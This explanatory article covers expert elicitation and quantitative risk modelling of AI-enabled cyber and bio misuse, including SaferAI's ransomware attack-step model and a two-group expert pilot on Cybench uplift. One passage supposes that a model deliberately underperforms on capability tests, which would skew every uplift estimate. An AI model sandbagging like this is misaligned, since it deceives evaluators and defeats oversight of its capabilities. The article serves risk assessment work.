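# Expert-elicited scenario probabilities in quantitative risk models for frontier AI

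## What are elicited scenario probabilities, and why do AI risk models use them?

An elicited scenario probability is a person's numerical estimate of how likely a defined sequence of events is, given under a set questioning procedure. Researchers collect these estimates for harms from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) because the record of past accidents, the usual source of risk figures, is thin or nonexistent. They then enter them into a risk model, which combines estimates for separate steps into a figure for the overall harm.

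The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* contains a typical example. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if they assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

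The 1.5% is how likely informed people think an epidemic is in 2028, given a stated condition. Neither number comes from counting events, since no one has observed a thousand years like 2028 and seen 15 epidemics. The estimate could be carefully reasoned and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

### The parts of a scenario

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a ransomware attack, a mid-level criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in its internet-facing software, copies the data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. In these models, a scenario is a sequence of events like this one, from the attempt to the harm.

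The model has four kinds of risk factor: the number of groups that try, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups make 10 attempts each a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million a year.

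If those numbers are for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, the $10 million is the baseline. If AI then raises the success rate to 8% and changes nothing else, expected damage becomes $16 million. The uplift, the change attributed to AI, is $6 million as a difference or 1.6 as a ratio. The baseline varies between studies. Murray and colleagues use a world where any AI the attackers have is too weak to solve even the easiest test task in the study. The Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it includes whatever AI progress the respondents expected.

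The last component is a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of AI capability. SaferAI, for example, uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with known difficulty. Experts estimate a risk factor assuming that a particular puzzle is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, then do the same for harder puzzles. These estimates map test performance to risk, and analysts can apply them to a new model without consulting the experts again.

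### Frequencies, beliefs and model outputs

A frequency is the number of times an event happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. Modellers use frequencies where they can find them, but the available ones rarely match the quantity they need. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) includes working notes for one step of a ransomware attack on a small company, in which the attackers get their own code running. The notes cite two statistics: 6% of one security vendor's alerts in early 2025 concerned suspicious scripts, and about half of companies, not necessarily small ones, had a modern detection product. Neither is the share of attempts that succeed. The team chose 50% as the most likely value, with a range from 20% to 90%, and warned that the source material was weak.

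That 50% is a degree of belief, because a person had to judge what the frequencies implied. The model calculates the annual damage figure at the end from many such judgements. That figure can be wrong if the judgements are wrong, or if the modellers left out a step or another route to the same harm.

Whether anyone can check a degree of belief depends on the question. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, distinguish forecasts from what they call latent quantities. A forecast concerns something that people will eventually observe, such as whether a large human-caused epidemic occurs in 2028. A latent quantity, such as the chance that a specified attacker gets past a specified defence, is a rate under assumptions, and the outcome of any single attack is consistent with many different rates. The distinction matters less for rare events, because a 2028 without such an epidemic would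 fit probabilities of 0.3% and 1.5% almost equally well.

Risk analysts also distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. Two attacks by the same group on similar companies may end differently because one administrator happened to be reading the alerts, and better data would not remove that variation. Not knowing whether such attacks succeed 20% or 90% of the time on average is epistemic uncertainty, which better data would reduce. In SaferAI's method, the experts' ranges express only their epistemic uncertainty about the average. Murray and colleagues concede that the model therefore probably understates total damage where a few extreme attacks cause most of it, and they would model those cases separately.

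### Why not use capability tests, or count the harm?

AI developers already test their models heavily. Their safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, and the company applies certain safeguards when a model reaches one. But capabilities are "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk", as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They cite the safety document for OpenAI's o1 model, which contains many separate measurements of biological capability but doesn't translate them into real-world risk.

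In a ransomware attack, an AI model that is excellent at breaking in adds little risk if criminals already break in easily and usually fail later, while moving through the network. A mediocre model could add much more if it lets ten times as many groups try. Capability tests miss this difference because they don't measure the number of attackers, their motives or the victims' defences. Risk models still use these tests as key risk indicators, but the tests match the modelled risks only loosely. For instance, Murray and colleagues had no suitable test for social engineering, so their experts had to extrapolate from tests on hacking puzzles and software bugs.

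Counting realised harm would avoid the problem, but some of the events have never happened. Matthew van der Merwe's study of catastrophic attacks on the US power grid is listed under *Threat Modeling* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The study counts an attack as catastrophic only if it cuts off power to some 100 million people for about a week, which is roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid. Even a record with no events can put an upper bound on the current rate, as the lack of biological attacks in recent years does, but it cannot show how far AI would change that rate.

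Where attacks are common, the records usually omit AI's role in them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not note an AI contribution, even when other sources confirm one. Incident reports often establish that an attack took place without naming the tools used. The total yearly cost of cybercrime is also disputed, and GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* surveyed 27 estimates to get a firmer baseline.

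AI systems also change faster than incident records accumulate. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles in May 2024. By the end of 2025, Murray and colleagues could cite a score of 60% for Claude 4.5. Attackers counted in incident data from mid-2024 therefore had much weaker tools. Jackson and colleagues also expect data on attacks made without AI, which are needed for comparison, to become steadily harder to find.

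This leaves expert judgement, which still depends on evidence. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to calibrate on. Elicitation turns partial evidence into the quantity a model needs, and there is good reason to trust the result less when the evidence is thinner.

### Origins in nuclear safety and at RAND

Nuclear engineers also had few accidents to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree works back from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forward from an initial failure through what the safety systems and operators do next. Analysts gave each branch a probability and combined the probabilities. NUREG-1150, an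 assessment of five US plants published in 1990, drew on several hundred experts, who estimated hundreds of parameters over several years.

AI researchers often cite this precedent, although it applies only partly. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but Jackson and colleagues stress that nobody can do this for a general-purpose system working in an open-ended environment.

The procedure for questioning experts comes from the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed at RAND, the American research organisation, in the 1950s and 1960s. Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) describes the method's purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* includes a photograph of one experiment in which participants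 sat in separate cubicles to keep their judgements independent.

In a Delphi study, each expert reads the briefing material and answers alone, giving written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the answers, including the arguments behind the unusual ones. The experts then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers converge. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group had to defend it or reconsider it.

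Pressure on outliers can make experts' estimates converge without making them more accurate. In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaire techniques.

### The IDEA protocol and its four-part question

Most of SaferAI's work uses a modified Delphi procedure that drops the search for consensus. Its name, IDEA, stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend a diverse group of about 10 to 20 people and set out the steps:

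1. Investigate: each expert clarifies what the questions mean, researches them and gives a first answer in private.
2. Discuss: the facilitator shows everyone's answers under codenames and asks what could make the true value high or low. The aim is to expose misread questions and share evidence.
3. Estimate: each expert answers again in private, and is free to change nothing.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second answers with a formula, often a plain average.

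Hemming and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. In the first round, every expert but one answered 0.50 or less, and the outlier raised the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, against a true value of 0.14. This is a single example picked for a guide, but it shows how discussion can bring a group's estimate closer to the truth.

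For each question, the facilitator asks the expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two bounds. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower answer would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside the range than inside it, which people seldom intend.

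Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst rescales the ranges before comparing them. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and a common target level S, the new bounds are

B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose an expert gives a low estimate of 20%, a high estimate of 60% and a best estimate of 30%, and is 60% confident in that range. Rescaling to 90% confidence widens the range to 15%–75%. The analyst cuts off any part of a rescaled range that falls below 0% or above 100%.

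Hemming and colleagues leave out the confidence question when eliciting the probability of a one-off event, because people would have to say how sure they are of their own degree of belief. Murray and colleagues keep it for the probabilities in their attack models. That is defensible, because an expert can be more or less sure about a success rate over many attacks.

Another departure, which is harder to defend, is that SaferAI gives its experts base rates and other context before they answer. Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background data until after the first round, because experts anchor on whatever numbers they see. In the pilot study by Murray and colleagues, the experts also got a baseline success rate of 25%, then had seven and a half minutes per puzzle to make a first estimate. Seeing that baseline may partly explain why their estimates were close to 25%.

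### Who has produced such figures for AI

That pilot, in March 2025, covered a single step, the creation of malware. In the same year, Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI enabled more science students to synthesise dangerous pathogens. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) is the full study behind the 0.3% and 1.5%. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most participants slightly lowered their outbreak forecasts after seeing the results of a laboratory trial.

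SaferAI published its general six-step method and the nine cyberattack models in December 2025. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for one ransomware scenario, and language models simulating experts produced estimates at a larger scale. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

In June 2026, MIT's much broader *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected probabilities from 272 experts from 37 countries for how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk would be over five years. In that study, "scenario" means a level of effort by governments and organisations to reduce the risks, not a chain of steps leading to a harm. A month later, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* modelled the risk from self-spreading malicious programs. The median respondent's probability of a worm attack causing at least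 $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled on the assumption that AI made the key hacking skill widely available.

Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity have focused on when a risk should trigger action. They proposed using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a regulatory threshold. In September 2026 some of them joined SaferAI and others to publish the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that is.

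## How does a chain of steps become a risk figure?

SaferAI's method turns judgements about single steps into an annual damage figure. Murray and colleagues divide the work into six stages:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into risk factors.
3. Estimate every factor for the baseline.
4. Choose a key risk indicator for each factor, in practice a test of AI hacking skill.
5. Ask experts what the factor would be if an AI model reached a given level on that test.
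6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The risk equation is the multiplication behind the earlier $10 million example:

expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success per attempt × harm per success

The risk figure is hard to calculate, mainly because the third term contains a chain of further probabilities and nobody knows any of the four terms exactly.

### Choosing scenarios, steps and inputs

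Murray and colleagues sorted attacks by actor, target and type, which gave 560 possible combinations, and modelled nine of them. They favoured attacks that are already common, dropped implausible ones such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and left out any where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. That last rule is sensible for a study of AI, but it means the average uplift across the nine probably overstates the average across all cybercrime.

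The team split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' methods under 14 objectives, called tactics. A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. In the model of ransomware against a small company, the team left out "persistence" (keeping access after a reboot) because a fast attacker can do without it. They also left out "defence evasion" because the chance of detection already lowers the estimates for other steps. They set the probabilities for scouting and preparation at 100% because a company can't stop criminals from scanning the internet or buying tools.

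These are their baseline estimates for the next eight steps:

| Step | What the attackers do | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Break in through a software flaw | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Execution | Get their own code running | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Discovery | Find the valuable systems and files | 70% | 85% | 95% |
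| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collection | Gather the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Command and control | Keep contact with their software | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |

The most likely values multiply to about 8%. The final stage, in which the group encrypts the data and demands payment, has its own estimates.

An expert reviews each baseline model. To see whether review catches bad inputs, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three, but for execution suggested 60%, between the original 50% and the false 85%. One forewarned reviewer therefore spotted errors of 20 to 65 percentage points. The test is weak evidence about whether reviewers catch errors of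 10 points, which matter a good deal when the probabilities of eight steps are multiplied.

For the AI estimates, the team assigned each factor to either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They picked about five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and told the experts to count a task as solved if the AI model succeeds more than nine times in ten. Analysts then interpolated between the answers. With ten factors and five tasks per factor, each expert makes 50 estimates per scenario in each round.

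To save effort, the team did not ask about steps with a baseline of 85% or more, reasoning that AI could add little to them. This is true of each step alone, but four of the eight steps in the table have baselines that high. If AI made all four certain to succeed, attacks would succeed about 1.7 times as often.

### The chain rule

The probability that an attack gets through every step is

P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

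where s₁ is success at the first step and the vertical bar means "given". Since failure at any step ends the attack, a group that has passed one step must have passed all the earlier ones. An expert therefore only has to suppose that the previous step succeeded.

The rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, as long as the experts give conditional probabilities. Suppose half of companies are careless and the rest careful, and a group always passes two particular steps at careless companies and never passes either at careful ones. Each step succeeds 50% of the time overall, but a group that has passed the first step must be at a careless company, so its chance of passing the second is 100%. The chance of passing both is therefore 50%. An expert who forgot the condition would give 50% for the second step, which would halve the result to 25%.

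Some steps contain several techniques, and the modellers combine these by one of three rules. Take two techniques that work 40% and 30% of the time:

- **AND**: the attacker needs both. If the techniques are independent, the step succeeds 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time.
- **OR**: either is enough, and the attacker can try both. The step succeeds 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 58% of the time.
- **CHOICE**: either is enough, but the attacker can only try one. If attackers pick each equally often, the step succeeds 35% of the time.

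Breaking in by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw is an OR. Smuggling data out through disguised network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick is a CHOICE, because trying one could expose the other. The OR formula assumes independence, so if the same alert administrator would stop both break-in techniques, the true figure could be as low as 40%.

### From a best guess to a distribution

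The analysts fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which only covers values from 0% to 100%. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always match a best guess and both ends of a range. For example, the execution estimate has a best guess of 50% and a range of 20% to 90%. A beta curve that peaks at 50% has to be symmetrical, so it can't match all three numbers.

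Numbers of groups, attempts and dollars have no natural upper limit. For these the analysts use a PERT distribution, a stretched beta curve with lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

The baseline number of ransomware groups has a most likely value of 10, and the team treats 1 and 40 as the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the curve extends above 40. If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the mean would be 13.5. Either way, the mean is well above the best guess because the number can be much higher than 10 but not much lower.

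Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. Many times over, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. Taking every factor from the same expert keeps a pessimist's high numbers together, so the result can differ from averaging the experts first and then multiplying.

Like the experts' ranges, the recorded results describe only uncertainty about the average. If 10% of them exceed $1 billion, the modellers can say there is a 10% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion, but not that there is a 10% chance of a year with more than $1 billion in actual damage, because the results leave out random variation between years. Murray and colleagues say their method supports claims such as "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", but the simulation they ran does not quite support them. They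 mention a two-level simulation that would separate uncertainty about the average from random variation, but left it out to keep the first version simple.

### A worked example

Suppose criminal groups each attempt 50 attacks a year. They get into the network in 50% of attempts, spread through it in 50% of those cases, and steal and encrypt the data in 40% of the cases where they spread. Each attempt has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10% chance of success, so each group succeeds five times a year on average.

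Two inputs are uncertain. There may be 10, 20 or 60 groups, and each success may cost the victim $50,000, $100,000 or $600,000. All the values are equally likely, and the two inputs are independent. The annual loss is then one of nine equally likely figures:

| | $50,000 per success | $100,000 per success | $600,000 per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 groups** | $2.5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
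| **20 groups** | $5 million | $10 million | $60 million |
| **60 groups** | $15 million | $30 million | $180 million |

The median number of groups (20) and the median cost ($100,000) together give a loss of $10 million, but the median of the nine losses is $15 million. The two figures differ because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones, so five of the nine combinations are above $10 million and only three are below.

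When the inputs are independent, multiplying their means gives the expected loss. The mean number of groups is 30 and the mean cost is $250,000, so the expected annual loss is 30 × 5 × $250,000, or $37.5 million. More than half of that comes from the single worst combination. Multiplying the middle estimates instead would give about a quarter of the expected loss.

Best guesses cause the same problem, because people asked for one tend to give the most likely value rather than the mean. Murray and colleagues call it statistically unsound to combine such values directly, so they fit the curves first.

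### Two other structures

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from a statement of what would be intolerable and works backwards. In its sample threshold, AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders fall behind, or the threat shifts rapidly or dramatically. The paper breaks this into variables for a Bayesian network. For phishing (sending deceptive messages to get information or access), the variables include the AI's command of language, the credibility of the message, how often filters catch it and how quickly defenders adapt. Each variable has a few possible states, with probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. A finished network would give the probability that the risk is in a state such as "high" or "intolerable", whereas SaferAI gives a sum of money.

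SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simplified ones. They give the overall chance of success but not, for instance, the chance of success at one step given success at another. In a fuller network, an analyst could enter an observed outcome and work back to its likely causes. The analyst could also update expert estimates with field data by treating each estimate as if it came from a certain number of cases. If an expert's 30% counts as 6 successes in 20 cases, and investigators then observe 20 successes in 40 real attempts, the new estimate is (6 + 20) / 60, or 43%.

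A Bayesian network needs many more inputs. A variable that depends on three others with four states each needs 64 sets of probabilities. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks and give no risk estimate. They report that no standard method exists for turning AI test results into the probabilities a network needs. SaferAI combines a Bayesian network with Monte Carlo simulation, which it runs on expert estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe the simulation as an alternative to Bayesian networks that typically requires historical data.

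Wisakanto and colleagues' *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) goes the other way, towards fewer and rougher inputs. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the formula has three terms:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The assessor then places the scenario in a ten-level matrix of severity and likelihood, whose bands span orders of magnitude. If the three terms are 30%, 1% and 10%, their product is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. If a band ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and still be in the right band. Wide bands therefore suit poor evidence, but they also mean that AI could double the risk without moving the scenario to another band. SaferAI's models are largely meant to detect changes of that size.

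### When the factors move together

In the worked example, the number of groups and the cost per success varied independently, and the expected loss was $37.5 million. Linking the two would change that figure even if every individual estimate stayed the same. If more groups always came with a higher cost per success, only three of the nine combinations could occur ($2.5 million, $10 million and $180 million), and the expected loss would rise to $64 million. If more groups always came with a lower cost per success, it would fall to $18 million.

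In reality, the factors probably do move together. Murray and colleagues expect more groups to try an attack when it is more likely to succeed, and note that their model leaves this link out. They could add it with a copula, a formula that links distributions without changing any of them individually. But this would require estimates of the strength of every link, presumably from the same experts who already have 50 questions to answer.

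The baseline also contains a less obvious link, between the number of attempts and the success rate. Criminals don't publish their failures, so there are few records of how often they try. One of the team's estimates starts instead from the three or four successful attacks that each criminal seems to manage per year. Dividing by an assumed success rate of 10% gives about 350 attempts a year for a group of ten. If the true rate were 5%, the same records would imply 700 attempts, and the expected number of successes would not change. When the simulation draws attempts and success rates separately, a lower success rate is no longer offset by more attempts. The link is only partial, because the team gave more weight to a staffing calculation that produced 150 attempts, and settled on 200.

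A shared error in the AI tests could distort the risk figure more. If evaluators fail to bring out what a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, every uplift estimate that relies on the test score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other parameter if they included it.

### Adaptive defenders and missing scenarios

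SaferAI assumes that defences stay constant while attackers' AI improves, and that safeguards don't limit attackers' use of the AI. Murray and colleagues defend the first assumption by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and the second by citing evidence that people can still get around the safeguards on leading models. Both assumptions are reasonable over a few months but become weaker over longer periods.

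Leaving out defence can change a risk estimate greatly. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated phishing messages, against 12% for traditional ones. The experiment also found that the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If every automated message had to pass that filter, fewer than 2 in 100 would lead to a click. Such a filter isn't in place everywhere, and attackers would adapt to it. Still, a modeller who entered only the click rates would report a large increase in risk, but could report a decrease after including the detection rate.

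Missing scenarios, by contrast, lower the total. Each of the nine models covers a narrow kind of attack. The ransomware model, for example, covers only ten-person groups that exploit a software flaw, target companies with 75 to 250 employees, and both steal and encrypt the data. Within a scenario, the modellers also set the "leak" term to zero, though it would normally account for routes to success that nobody thought of. The models leave out entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack as well.

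The sum of the nine estimates leaves out some cyber risk, but it is a lower bound on the total only if the estimates themselves are not too high. They could be too high because they are based on constant defences and unrestricted access.

### More detail than the data can bear

The figure of 10 ransomware groups is itself the result of a chain. The team started from roughly 700 affiliates, criminals who attack with ransomware rented from its developers. They assumed that about a third, rounded to 200, are ten-person groups. They also assumed that 40% of these target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder get in through a software flaw. The last two percentages come from published statistics on attacks, but the one-third share is only an assumption. The range of 1 to 40 is suitably wide, but its width shows how little the data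 constrain such a specific model.

Small biases also compound. An expert who overstates each of the eight step probabilities by a tenth will overstate the chance of passing all eight by a factor of 2.1. Random errors partly cancel out over a long chain, but the error from consistently overrating or underrating attackers grows with every step.

Murray and colleagues are aware that splitting an attack into more steps involves a trade-off. Narrower questions are easier to answer, and the answers help identify which step limits the attacker. But a detailed model leaves out routes that an expert answering a broader question might have allowed for. Experts may also picture different methods at each step, so that their combined answers don't describe a coherent attack. The team's rule is to stop splitting a step when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than it removes. This is typically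 the case when data exist on the outcome but not on how attackers achieve it. No one has measured where that point is, so applying the rule also requires judgement.

### Would it be better to ask for the total?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the chain is worth building if the aim is an accurate total. Roger guesses that cybersecurity experts would do better if someone described the AI model to them in detail and asked directly for the likely annual damage.

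The main reason is that the chain may leave out the most important effects. Attacks could become much more common once they are very profitable. Defenders who are losing a lot of money will spend more on protection, and the easiest targets will run out. Governments might intervene if the damage became severe. An expert estimating the total can allow for all of this, at least roughly, which a fixed multiplication can't do. Roger does want experts to explain their forecasts, using explicit models where they help, and would use answers to narrow questions as evidence for an overall judgement.

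SaferAI's researchers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. They also pointed to three studies from 1988 to 1996, cited in a standard textbook on elicitation, in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates. An overall estimate alone would not show which step AI helps most, which is one of the main things they want to learn. They also worry that experts asked a broad question would each imagine a different set of attacks, so nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the risk or had understood the question differently.

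They had also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger answered that this is a bad reason to prefer such questions, which seems right. If experts agree about every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. By choosing a structure, the modellers then hide that disagreement without resolving it.

Neither side has a direct test of accuracy. SaferAI's researchers concede that the old studies may not apply to models like theirs, and that errors in combining the steps could cancel out any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed model, but have lacked the time and the money to pay experts. A first version would need only one more question for people who are already answering 50. If an expert's direct estimate were ten times the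 figure implied by the same expert's step estimates, the modellers could ask whether the model was missing something the expert knew about or the expert had not worked out what the step estimates implied.

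## What did cybersecurity experts estimate, and where did they split?

SaferAI has asked cybersecurity experts twice how much AI would help criminals. In a pilot in March 2025, some experts thought an AI model that can solve hard hacking puzzles would give criminals at least a 70% chance of getting through one step of an attack, and the others said 38%. Later that year, nine experts worked through a whole ransomware attack and disagreed most about how many groups would attack, how often and at what cost. Both studies measured AI skill with the Cybench puzzles. AI models have since solved nearly all of them, so the experts' answers about strong models now matter most.

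### The pilot: one step and five puzzles

The attack in the pilot starts with deceptive emails tailored to staff at a large US company in the S&P 500. If someone falls for one, the criminals install malware, spread through the network and steal data or money. Murray and colleagues asked the experts only about the malware step, telling them to assume that the emails had worked and that the criminals could use the AI model without restrictions. The 25% baseline came from professional forecasters in another study.

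A Cybench puzzle hides a short piece of text, called a flag, which the solver finds by analysing or breaking into some software. A puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in a competition. For the five puzzles in the pilot, these times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. In the easiest, the solver reads a malicious script and picks out two hidden pieces of the flag. In the hardest, Frog WAF, the solver has to run code on a web server behind a firewall that blocks all digits and many common programming words. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of creating malware if that puzzle was the hardest task the AI could solve.

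The leading models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reliably solved most puzzles of up to about half an hour but few harder ones. Murray and colleagues concluded from a curve fitted to the answers that these models raised the attack's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. A model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. If nothing else changed, expected losses would grow in proportion, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the early 2025 models and 1.6 to 2.6 for the stronger one.

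### Two groups, two answers

The experts worked in two separate groups. These are their final answers, in percent, with the average calculated from them:

| Puzzle (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 | 28 |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 28, 28 | 36 |
| Unbreakable (2 hours) | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 35 |
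| Just Another Pickle Jail (4 hours) | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 | 48 |
| Frog WAF (5½ hours) | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 | 58 |

On the easiest puzzle, everyone's estimate was close to the baseline. On the fourth, Group A answered 55–60% and Group B 33%. The average for Frog WAF was 58%, but no one answered between 38% and 70%. The average also depends on how many people from each group answered the later questions. With two people from Group A and three from Group B, it would have been about 51%.

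Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves complex problems would supply what they lack. They also thought the harder puzzles came close to real malware development. Group B replied that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while building working malware involves handling many connected problems at once. They added that few people know how to set up an AI model to do this work well.

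The disagreement is therefore about what stops criminals now. Group A is right to expect a large effect if criminals mostly lack technical skill, but an AI that can solve puzzles helps much less if they mostly struggle to make all the parts of an attack work together against a particular company. The puzzles can't settle this, and Murray and colleagues say building more of them won't help. They recommend uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a realistic task with AI and others without it.

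The written reasons give some cause to discount Group A's highest answers. One member found the fourth puzzle, Frog WAF, very impressive, "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage". The other two said they might be overestimating its difficulty, one because of weak Java skills. All three still answered 70% or more for that puzzle. They may have been reacting partly to how hard it looked, which is a poor guide to how useful the skill would be to a criminal.

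Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's answers as a conservative lower bound on the uplift. But only two people in that group gave answers for the harder puzzles, and the true uplift could be lower than their estimates.

### Did the discussion create the split?

Each group discussed each puzzle for five minutes and then answered again. The IDEA protocol doesn't require agreement, but the answers within each group became more similar. On the fourth puzzle, the difference between the groups' answers grew.

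Before the experts discussed that puzzle, Group A's answers were 40%, 55% and 60%, and Group B's were 32% and 35%. The lowest answer in Group A was five percentage points above the highest in Group B. After the discussion, the expert at 40% moved to 55% and both members of Group B settled on 33%, so the gap grew to 22 points.

One member of Group B said the discussion led them to focus more on the question "is this challenge representative of a real network environment" and less on whether the task was hard. This is Group B's whole argument, and it may be a good one, but it spread through a discussion that Group A didn't hear.

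Part of the difference between the groups probably predated the discussion. In their first answers, before any discussion, two members of Group B gave 25% and 25.5%, while everyone in Group A gave between 27% and 35%. The third member of Group B started at 75% and came down to 30% after the discussion, which looks like a corrected misunderstanding. The organisers had split colleagues between the groups and put people from the public and private sectors in both, but they couldn't balance the groups by opinion.

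With so few people, nobody can separate the effect of discussion from that of who was in each group. Either way, the five final answers to the harder puzzles are closer to two independent opinions than to five, so a confidence interval calculated for five will be too narrow. Changing the groups between puzzles, or showing each group the other's reasons before the final answers, would have made the two effects easier to separate.

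### Missing answers and an unclear question

The organisers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and nine took part. Two left after an hour. The analysts excluded two of the seven who finished because they had misunderstood the question, as later conversations confirmed. The published table also lists seven people, but two of them have no entries after the second puzzle and appear to be the two who left early. If so, the table omits the excluded answers, and readers can't see how much the misunderstanding affected the results.

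It was reasonable to exclude the two of the seven finishers who answered a different question, but others may have misread it slightly. Participants asked whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or just once, how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and how good they were at using AI. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering with different assumptions. These differences could explain some of the gap between the groups, since an expert who imagines criminals with little AI experience will give a lower figure.

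The question also asked about "creating malware", although the step in the model is developing and deploying it. One member of Group A justified higher answers partly by saying that the AI could help attackers spread inside the network, which belongs to the next step in the full scenario. Analysts who multiplied such an answer by an estimate for that next step would count the same help twice.

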